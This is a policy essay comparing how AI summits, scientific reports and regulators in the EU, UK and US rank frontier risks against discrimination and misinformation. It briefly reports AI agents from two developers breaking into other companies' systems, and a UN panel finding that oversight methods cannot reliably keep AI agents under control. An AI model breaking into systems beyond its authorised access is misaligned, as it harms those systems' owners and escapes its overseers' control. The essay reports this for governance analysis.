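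People worried about frontier risks thought the Paris summit had abandoned caution. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about security dangers. US Vice President JD Vance gave such critics another reason to object when he told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Present harms did not necessarily gain the attention that frontier risks lost, because much of the summit was about investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France there.

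India called its event an "impact" summit and organised it around seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, and another was inclusion. In a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to institutions that are ready for AI. He also called fair access to computing power and data essential. On this view, one of the main dangers for a country is being left without AI.

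| Summit | Frontier risks | Discrimination | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | The main subject | In a list of wider concerns | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Seoul, 2024 | An agreement to work on thresholds for severe risk | General words about inclusivity and the full spectrum of risks | The same general words |
| Paris, 2025 | Praise for the earlier summits | General words about human rights and gender equality | A promise to keep addressing risks to information |
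| New Delhi, 2026 | Part of "safe and trusted AI", one of seven themes | Closest to the theme of inclusion | No theme of its own |

Frontier risks have been the main subject of one summit, and summits have twice set a specific task related to them. No summit has had discrimination as its main subject.

### The case against a narrow scope

Two months before Bletchley, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) set out in *Seizing the 'AI moment'* why the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a broader summit. They sorted AI harms into four groups: accidents, such as a car crash or discrimination in sifting job applications; misuse, such as generating misinformation; harms from making AI, such as poor working conditions and environmental damage; and structural harms, such as concentrated power. Misinformation appears in two groups because they also count its combined effect on democratic institutions as a structural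 harm. They thought all four could reasonably count as "safety", a word people use broadly for food, medicines and air travel.

Davies and Birtwistle also objected to using the frontier as a dividing line. There was no agreed way to decide whether a model was at the frontier, and some people in the industry claimed that no model then in use qualified. The frontier also moves with every release, which makes it a poor target for regulation. They thought risk depends heavily on where people use a system, so a model far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm in a new setting.

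They went too far when they wrote that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would "in practice place all existing AI systems out of scope". Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models that people already use, and AI-written attack scripts now exist outside the laboratory. The point about settings has held up much better, since even small, old models can be biased when companies use them in hiring.

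Davies and Birtwistle argued that a summit did not have to choose between kinds of risk, because testing before release, accountability for companies and a say for the public would help with many of them at once. The argument works well for the design of regulation but less well for a two-day meeting, where ministers have limited time and can make only so many promises that anyone will check afterwards.

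### A summit with two tracks

After Seoul, a group of researchers tried to work out what the summits should cover in future. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo with thirty authors, considered three options for the scope:

1. The governance of advanced AI, with a focus on safety, as at Bletchley. They thought this would allow concentrated work but might seem too negative.
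2. The governance of advanced AI plus its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery. Seoul was the precedent.
3. The governance of advanced AI plus other topics that have no special connection with it, such as misinformation in general. France had chosen this for Paris.

They used "advanced AI" to mean general-purpose or specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones of the day, a slightly wider category than frontier AI. Misinformation could therefore belong under any of the options. If delegates discuss how the best models might make it worse, it is a question about advanced AI. If they discuss it in general, it belongs only under the widest option, and the memo warns that a summit could then be drawn into disputes about regulating social media and involve many more companies.

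All three options begin from what the memo calls a "foundational premise", that advanced AI must remain the central focus, so the memo never considers a summit mainly about discrimination. It defends the premise on the grounds that bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the United Nations already dealt with AI broadly, and that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. It also cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer partly because its scope was clear. The comparison is only partly convincing, because governments can measure ozone-depleting chemicals and keep a stable list of them, while the most capable AI systems change as companies release new products.

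Their solution was a *two-track model*. Track 1 would deal with the governance and safety of advanced AI. Its members would qualify through criteria such as national AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, a concentration of expert talent, or regulation. The memo suggests sixteen possible members:

- Australia, Canada, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States
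- the European Union, along with France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain as separate members

Leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how advanced AI could serve the public interest and what it means for society. The host would set the agenda for Track 2.

Members of Track 1 would choose the hosts from among themselves and make up the committee that steers the series. The memo also recommends that governments concentrate their political declarations on Track 1.

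Track 2 is mostly about opportunities, so the two tracks do not simply separate frontier risks from present harms. For example, a hiring tool that ranks older women too low would not belong in Track 1 if it were built on a three-year-old model, because that model is no longer advanced. It would also fit poorly in Track 2, where delegates would discuss what advanced AI can do for the public. The memo leaves such cases to other international bodies but does not examine whether they would take them.

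The paper acknowledges part of the problem, conceding that a focus on advanced AI alone "may also create artificial divisions within the broader field of AI governance". It defends the focus on the grounds that the challenges of advanced AI are unusual, that its effects could be very large, and that rules in different countries need to be coherent. These are good reasons for giving advanced AI its own track, but they do not show that the remaining subjects will get a forum that heads of government attend.

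Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reported that the series had grown in size and global participation, the New Delhi summit had produced a declaration, and governments had announced hosts through 2028. But the summits still ran on informal arrangements. The agenda depended on the host, and each host improvised a secretariat. Velasco and colleagues thought this limited the summits' long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks and a more durable secretariat, and added that wider public engagement should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

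That last concern is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, because the people who work on frontier risks now feared that a summit with such a broad agenda would draw attention away from their subject.

### Who attends and what they discuss

The two-track model ties the number of countries taking part to the risks they discuss, though governments could decide these separately. The argument for a small group is that it can reach a definite agreement and includes the countries able to influence the developers. Both advantages could also apply to talks about risks other than frontier ones.

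The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 suggests that a small group of rich countries meeting with AI companies can take up a present harm when its members want to. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, describe how France invited executives from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to join the leaders. The participants looked like the membership of Track 1 without China. Yet one of the nine declarations the leaders adopted was about protecting children online, and they promised coordinated measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which is a present harm by any definition.

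*Breaking Down AI Safety* (Hung, 2025) proposes supplementing the broad summits with specialised groups, which could meet as parallel panels at a summit or at separate conferences. Hung argues that people at the summits talk past each other because "AI safety" can mean anything from human extinction to privacy, and that they engage less deeply as the agenda widens. Hung would still keep the broad meetings because they help governments, companies, researchers and civil society form a shared view and compare priorities.

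Hung divides the subject by problem, whereas the two-track model of Velasco and colleagues divides it first by how capable the system is. One of Hung's suggested conferences is about the fairness of algorithms, so discrimination would get its own forum, which it does not under the two-track model. Each of Hung's groups would also have a balanced mix of participants, while Track 1 would select its members partly for their AI capabilities.

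Hung expected agreement to come more easily on small, well-defined problems, and thought participants could then combine the results into a wider framework. This is plausible for technical questions, such as how to test a model for bias, but less so for deciding which problem should come first, since participants at a conference on fairness and at one on biological weapons will each conclude that their own subject needs more money. Hung acknowledged that many panels could overstretch the available people and resources. Small countries would be worst affected, because they cannot send a delegation to every panel.

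Cihon, Maas and Kemp had considered the choice more generally in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), looking at the history of international bodies in other fields, such as trade and the environment. A single central organisation has more political weight and avoids duplicated work. It can also make "forum shopping" harder, where governments and companies take an issue to whichever body will treat them most favourably. But central organisations are slow and can be brittle. They also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because countries that dislike the rules will stay away.

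They concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be good, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because governments would find it hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to continue for now, and advised watching whether the separate bodies organise themselves into something adequate.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp accept having several forums, as Hung does, but for different reasons. Hung thinks specialisation improves discussion, while they are more worried about locking in a mistake. On either argument, the separate forums could still leave gaps between them. Scientific assessment is a good place to check for gaps, because two bodies in that field have deliberately tried to divide the work.

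### Two scientific reports

In 2024 the *International AI Safety Report* was still a British-led project with a one-year mandate, and the UN was negotiating over a panel of its own. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) examined how the two should fit together. It argued that no single report could be fast, rigorous, comprehensive and politically accepted at once. A narrow report would annoy countries that care more about access to AI than about its dangers, while a broad one would take longer and give governments more to disagree about.

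They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over a cycle of several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved. Their main model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists write the full assessment but representatives of 195 governments approve its summary line by line. The process takes five to seven years and can water down the text, but governments find it harder to disown conclusions they have approved. A separate body would publish a narrow report on advanced AI every year, and independent scientists would control the text.

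Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against a process led purely by scientists. They feared it would dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. They discussed a UN committee on radiation that works roughly this way, with scientists in charge and governments only reviewing drafts, but thought it succeeded partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee has only 31 member countries.

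The UN went ahead with a broad panel but gave scientists control of its report. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, the panel's 40 members come from all the UN's regions, serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over what to include. The report reflects a broad consensus among them, and no government approved it line by line. The panel is to report annually. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because doing so would politicise the evidence.

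Bengio also chairs the narrow report. It deliberately left some subjects covered in its 2025 edition to the UN panel and other assessments. These included bias, privacy, the environment and copyright. The table compares the two reports.

| Subject | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A chapter | A large part of the section on AI agents |
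| Cyberattacks | A chapter | Covered at length, with a case study |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A chapter | Mainly a gap in the evidence; military aspects excluded |
| Misinformation and manipulation | A chapter | A section on "shared reality" and part of another |
| Jobs | A chapter | Part of a section on the economy |
| Discrimination | Dropped after 2025 | A few short passages |
| Environment | Dropped after 2025 | Covered, with a further brief planned |
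| Benefits of AI | Mentioned, but not the focus | Covered throughout |

The UN report covers more subjects, but only the narrow report covers biological weapons in full. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so its members left out autonomous weapons and any military side of chemical and biological technology. They say AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

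Frontier risks have not been diluted in the way Pouget and colleagues feared. The panel calls AI agents a "governance step change" and warns that current oversight methods cannot adequately manage the danger of losing control of them. It finds no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. Its case study on hacking describes how a new model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be exceptionally secure. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets.

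Both reports give misinformation substantial attention. The UN panel distinguishes three effects on public life. People gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which the panel calls "epistemic erosion". Liars can dismiss genuine recordings as fakes (the "liar's dividend"). And anyone can fake wide public agreement. The panel also cites experiments in which 15% to 40% of the claims made by models optimised for persuasion were probably misinformation. The false claims persuaded people as well as the true ones.

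The panel found that developers can train small, freely available models to be as persuasive as frontier ones, which makes misinformation harder to classify as a frontier risk. If that is right, a forum that deals only with the most capable systems will miss many of the tools that propagandists use.

The panel gives discrimination little attention. Its two-sentence entry on the right to non-discrimination notes that biased AI can lead to illegal discrimination and that the harm often falls on marginalised people. A passage on inequality cites research on hiring algorithms, but only to support one general sentence. The panel says much more about language. It reports, for example, that machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides. Such errors are a serious form of unequal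 treatment, but knowing about them would not help someone find out whether an employer's software is biased against older applicants.

The panel's choice of technology may be part of the reason. Pouget and colleagues had criticised the first version of the narrow report for leaving out systems such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. The UN panel also focused on general-purpose systems. It does discuss surveillance and algorithms that amplify divisive content, but it treats AI built for a single task mainly as a source of benefits, in fields such as medicine and farming. Many of the tools that sort job applicants, tenants and benefit claimants are built for a single task.

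The narrow report left out bias partly because a broader report was coming, but the broader report had very little on bias. This gap may close, since the broader report was preliminary and states that it does not cover everything, and the United Nations (2026) expects a first comprehensive report in 2027. The panel has also announced briefs on pressing issues in the meantime. The subjects it lists include child safety, the environment and the legal system, but not discrimination, though the list is not exhaustive.

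The two reports share experts as well as subjects. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers on the narrow report. Pouget and colleagues had recommended sharing experts to coordinate without merging. They also warned the UN not to rely too much on the narrow report, because some countries might feel excluded.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion among policy experts, some of whom thought that international forums were converging in their view of AI risks, partly because of these two reports. But the UN panel cites the narrow report for several of its central claims, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on the goodwill of developers. Agreement on those claims is some evidence, because two groups of scientists have endorsed the same assessment, but it is weaker evidence than two independent findings.

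The narrow report also lacks the permanent home that Pouget and colleagues wanted for it. They compared three candidates:

- The network of AI safety institutes had close connections with the industry but few member countries.
- The OECD had long experience of producing technical reports every year, but had a reputation as a club of rich nations.
- The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, was the most independent and inclusive, but had less secure funding.

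None of them has taken over, and Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The British institute has been told not to focus on bias, but Bengio attributes the report's narrower scope to extensive consultation. There is no reason to think that a minister dictated it, though it would be easier to be sure if another institution hosted the report.

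### The institutes' network, the Paris Call and the UN dialogue

The network of AI safety institutes belongs on the narrow side. It grew out of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The same group had met the companies at Bletchley. By January 2025 the network had nine national members (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU's AI Office. The members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes have done from their own names.

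The members compare and develop methods for testing advanced models. Their work extends beyond catastrophic risks, and at their first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, they made AI-generated content one of their priorities. But the network can do little about discrimination if its leading members are instructed to work on something else. Another limitation is China's absence. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and lose interest.

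The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 2026, is closer to Track 1 in its mix of governments and companies. The news site The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" that six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the United States or China. The main argument for a small group is that it contains the governments with authority over the leading developers, but this one lacks the two most important, the United States and China.

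All 193 UN member states could take part in the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. Frontier risks fit under safety and discrimination fits under human rights, while misinformation could come up under either. Like the scientific panel, the Dialogue excludes military uses. It cannot make binding rules.

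The Dialogue's future is less secure than its size suggests. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among experts, some of whom saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments from the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract.

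In the six months before the Geneva session, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions, which are some of the best available evidence of what governments want from these meetings. Governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI and have a say in it. Most of the other groups that replied ranked safety first. Advocates of frontier risks and advocates of present harms have mostly argued with each other, but in a forum of 193 states both also have to compete with countries that are more worried about missing out on AI.

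## How regulators choose among the risks in their remit

A regulator never has enough staff to deal with every AI risk in its remit, so it may leave most of them alone. Officials can rank risks by expected loss, respond to complaints, meet statutory deadlines, follow a minister's instructions, or take on whatever their current staff know how to do. Most regulators combine these methods, and few publish how they do so. The choice of method matters because each tends to favour one group of risks before anyone has looked at a particular case.

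### Expected loss

The *expected loss* from a risk is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that unfair refusals of jobs and loans cost 10,000 people £2,000 each a year. These refusals are already happening, so the expected loss is the full £20 million a year. Suppose AI might also cause a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 each year, the expected loss is £100 million, five times the loss from refusals. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is £10 million, half the loss from refusals.

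The two risks rank equally at a probability of 1 in 50,000. A regulator using this method therefore has to know whether the true probability is higher or lower than that, and nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event so precisely. Fifty years without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence either way, because such a record would be 99.5% likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000 and 99.95% likely if it were 1 in 100,000.

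Officials could instead average the two estimates, weighted by their confidence in each. If *c* is their confidence that the higher one is right, the expected loss in millions of pounds is 100*c* + 10(1 − *c*), which exceeds 20 once *c* is above one-ninth. An official who thinks there is a 12% chance that the higher estimate is right should therefore put the catastrophe first. The method tends to favour frontier risks because high estimates dominate the average even when few people believe them, and there is no obvious upper limit on the damage someone can imagine. This also makes the method easy to abuse, since an agency that wants a larger budget can exaggerate the possible damage.

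The £20 million figure is also uncertain, because many people never learn that software treated them unfairly. Researchers can improve the estimate by sampling real decisions, but they cannot do the same for the catastrophe.

Expected loss also leaves out how much a regulator could reduce each risk. Suppose a team of inspectors could prevent a tenth of the unfair refusals, saving £2 million a year. If the same team could instead reduce the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of its present level, it would save £1 million on the higher estimate and £100,000 on the lower. The team should then work on refusals, even if the expected loss from catastrophe is five times that from refusals. If it could reduce the chance of catastrophe by a twentieth, it would save £5 million on the higher estimate and should work on catastrophe instead. Nobody has measured how much a year of inspections reduces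 the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Why rights are different

Better estimates would still not settle how regulators should treat discrimination, because the law does not permit it just because the total benefits exceed the total harm. If a company saved £30 million a year by using the software behind those unfair refusals, society would be £10 million better off on paper, but the company would still be breaking the law.

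In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the city's water and power department had acted unlawfully by making female employees pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund. The department charged women more because they live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer. The average was accurate and the extra cost was real, but the court reasoned that the Civil Rights Act protects individuals, and many women would not live longer than the average man. It also found that the Act contains no defence based on the cost of equal treatment.

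Such a right means that nobody should have to accept worse treatment because others benefit. If a large enough gain could override the right, small minorities would lose it first, because their losses add little to any total. The protection has limits. An employer can defend a test that unintentionally disadvantages one group if it measures something the job requires, such as the strength to carry a person out of a fire.

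However, a worker can have a right against an employer without being entitled to an investigation by the regulator. A regulator that can carry out only ten investigations has to leave the eleventh victim to go to court without its help. People also have a right to life, which a catastrophe would violate on an enormous scale. Rights give a regulator a reason not to disregard harm to 10,000 people just because the estimated harm from another risk is larger, but they don't determine which cases it should take first.

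### Complaints, duties, instructions and staff

A regulator that relies on complaints will deal mostly with present harms, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to file complaints. The regulator still has to choose among the complaints it receives. For example, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) received about 88,000 charges of discrimination in the 2024 fiscal year and filed about 110 lawsuits.

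Complaints are also a poor guide to harms that people do not notice. A rejected applicant rarely sees how software ranked the others, and someone deceived by a fabricated video does not know there is anything to complain about. For frontier risks, the nearest equivalent of a victim who complains is an employee who sees a company skip a safety test. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU's AI Office has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and a complaints tool for the public.

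Legal duties push regulators towards the risks that legislators wrote into law, which could belong to either group. Biber argues in *The Importance of Resource Allocation in Administrative Law* (2008) that when someone challenges an agency for failing to act, American courts balance the agency's freedom to decide how to use limited resources against its duty to follow clear commands from Congress. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), it required the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases.

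Biber thinks courts are right to enforce explicit duties even when this disrupts an agency's plans. He argues that the people a regulation protects find it hard to organise, monitor the agency and lobby for themselves, so the gap between what a statute requires and what the agency does can easily grow. This argument applies equally to job applicants and to the public exposed to a cyberattack.

Duties are harder to neglect when they have deadlines. Lee's *Beyond Agency Core Mission* includes deadlines among the ways to make agencies attend to tasks outside their core mission, the narrow set of goals that people come to regard as an agency's real job. The EU recently introduced a deadline for its AI Office, which must reply within four months when a national authority asks it to act on a system that only the office supervises. If the office declines, it must give reasons.

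Political direction can favour any risk and can change within a day. Peter Kyle told the UK AI Security Institute not to focus on bias. He justified its focus on security by citing what the public expected of such a body and a "clear upward trend" in dangerous capabilities over the previous 18 months. He did not compare the damage from the two kinds of risk. Ministers are entitled to make such judgements, and voters can remove them from office. But when an agency prioritises the risks a minister chooses, it has not necessarily found that those risks are the largest.

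Staff expertise also influences an agency's choices. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that most people in the office's AI safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They are well equipped to examine a hacking incident, but less obviously equipped to judge whether a hiring test is fair. An equality regulator with many lawyers and few engineers is likely to be better equipped to judge the hiring test than to examine the hacking incident.

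The number of companies also matters. Only a few build the most capable models, while many thousands of employers screen applicants with software. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI, who argued that the AI Office had only about 35 people working on enforcement and should concentrate them on that small group of developers. A staff of that size could plausibly question every leading developer but could not inspect the employers of one large city. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks, and warned against ignoring biological weapons or loss of control merely because there had been no visible "warning shot".

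### The EU's two timetables

Legislators set priorities when they decide which rules start first. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to investigate and fine them since 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, were to start on the same day, but the Commission proposed delaying them (Euronews, 2025).

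According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that proposal would have started the high-risk rules when technical standards were ready, and in December 2027 at the latest. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets fixed dates instead. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started.

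| EU rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's power to investigate and fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
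| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The marks should make AI-generated misinformation easier to detect, so rules on that present harm have been delayed by four months, and rules on discrimination by sixteen.

The European Parliament and Council blame the postponement of the hiring rules on late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. This is plausible, because one office supervises the model developers, while the hiring rules need standards for many kinds of product and competent authorities in 27 countries. The timetable therefore reflects how hard the rules are to enforce as well as how much legislators care about them. But the Code of Practice for general-purpose models was also late, appearing in July 2025 instead of May, and legislators did not postpone the developers' duties.

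The Omnibus still treats some present harms as urgent. It bans AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company can therefore check its hiring software for bias more easily, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet oblige it to.

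Products lawfully on sale before the relevant date, such as hiring tools, can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until the company significantly changes their design. Also from December 2027, some public and private bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft form for this assessment.

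The delay weakens the argument that discrimination could be left off the Code of Practice's short list of risks because the same Act had better rules for systems that make decisions about people. Those rules will now start sixteen months after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties behind the Code. Until they do, an applicant in Lyon has French and European equality law, but not the extra protection that was supposed to make a second set of duties unnecessary.

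Meanwhile the AI Office has started work on the models. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, and asked extra questions about models that may pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail. Uuk reports that it asked about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU, the companies' response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

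The European Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks these rules address, but its known questions to the two companies are about security and control. Those questions are a reasonable response to real break-ins. However, they also mean that incidents are determining which risks the Commission asks about, and a slow, hidden bias in a model is unlikely to cause an incident.

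### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, organisations using such systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems' effects and run risk-management programmes. Legislators tried twice in 2025 to amend the law and failed, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. They did postpone its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

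The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that starts on 1 January 2027 and covers only technology used in "consequential decisions". DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties are mostly notice, transparency, record-keeping and human review.

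According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general will usually have to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Developers and users of a system can also be liable for unlawful discrimination under existing law, each in proportion to its fault.

The new law could still help applicants, because people who know that software took part in a decision are more likely to suspect discrimination and complain, and they have records to examine. But the old law would have required companies to look for bias before anyone lost a job. Under the new one, a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination and then prove it under existing laws.

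California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, became law more than a year after Colorado's original act and has been in force since January 2026. SB 53 places most of its duties on a handful of very large developers, while Colorado's act would have covered businesses throughout the state, each with costs and a reason to object. Rules against discrimination in everyday use are therefore likely to meet wider opposition, so the histories of the two laws don't necessarily show that American legislators care more about catastrophe.

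### Staff and money

Some bodies in this field also publish their staff numbers or spending. The British figures below are approximate and date from about 2024 and 2025. The AI Office figures come from Soares and are for July 2026.

| Body | Resources | Subjects covered | Can it act against a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | General-purpose models, some AI systems, and AI policy more widely | Yes, including fines |
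| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Severe risks from advanced AI | No |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | £17 million a year; about 200 staff | Equality law in Britain and much of human rights law | It can investigate and go to court |
| UK data protection regulator | About 1,000 staff, funded mainly by fees from organisations that use personal data | All use of personal data | Yes, including fines |

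The AI Security Institute has almost four times the budget of the equality regulator, which also covers schools, housing, public services and every kind of employer. Britain therefore spends more on frontier risks than on discrimination by AI.

The two bodies' budgets are hard to compare because they pay for different things. The institute needs large amounts of computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. An equality lawyer can examine an employer's hiring records for much less. Victims of discrimination can also sue, and lawyers sometimes take their cases for a share of the winnings. No similar group of private litigants checks whether a model might escape its developer's control.

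The totals also don't show how much of a general regulator's work concerns AI. The data protection regulator has far more staff than the institute, but most of them deal with matters such as lost records and nuisance calls. In 2024 it published audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The auditors made almost 300 recommendations. This work was directly relevant to hiring bias, but a table of budgets would not show it.

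Counting enforcement cases also has problems. A low number is consistent with either widespread compliance or neglect, and the AI Security Institute has brought no cases because it has no power to do so. The equality regulator helped fund a claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost his work with Uber Eats after its facial recognition checks repeatedly failed to match him. The company settled in 2024. One such case may persuade other companies to test their software, or it may be all that a small budget allows.

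Oversight of frontier risks is underfunded by some standards. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in the Lawfare article, found the AI Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission has proposed adding 38 employees to the office, but this depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission has also warned that enforcement depends on member states giving their national authorities adequate resources, and those authorities will supervise most hiring tools.

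Governments also fund the promotion of AI. In November 2025, DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. That money covers several years, so it is not directly comparable with an annual budget, but it is far more than the institute or the equality regulator receives in a year. A larger share of funding for one group of risks therefore need not have come from funding for the other.

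### The retreat of the US employment commission

The United States is the clearest example of political direction overriding the other methods. The National Law Review reports that President Trump's April 2025 order against disparate-impact claims directed agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they rely on that theory, and the EEOC chair to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that used it.

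Disparate impact is shown largely by comparing how often different groups succeed. Under a federal rule of thumb from 1978, a hiring practice is suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. If a program passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60% of the men's, and the employer may have to show that the program measures something the job requires. A single rejected applicant has no access to these numbers, so the theory works best when an agency can demand them.

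The administration objects that the theory pressures employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits, which is itself a form of discrimination. The order calls disparate-impact liability "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution", as quoted in Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*. The concern is serious, and American judges have disagreed about it for decades. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the order could change only how agencies enforce it.

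To carry out the order, the EEOC told its staff on 15 September 2025 to close, by the end of the month, all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions. Staff were to send the workers letters by 31 October giving them permission to sue. According to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025), a worker has 90 days from receiving the letter to file a case in federal court. Charges that also alleged intentional discrimination stayed open, but Littler, a law firm that represents employers, reports that staff had instructions to investigate only the allegation of intentional discrimination.

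A worker named Cross sued the EEOC after it dismissed her charge. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) summarises her argument that federal law requires the commission to investigate such claims and try to settle them, so closing them all is unlawful. Her case is close to the kind in which Biber thinks courts should intervene, because under Title VII the commission "shall" investigate charges. But federal courts have usually refused to let workers sue the EEOC over how it handled a charge, on the grounds that they can sue the employer instead. Seyfarth Shaw thought one worker's case was unlikely to change the commission's priorities.

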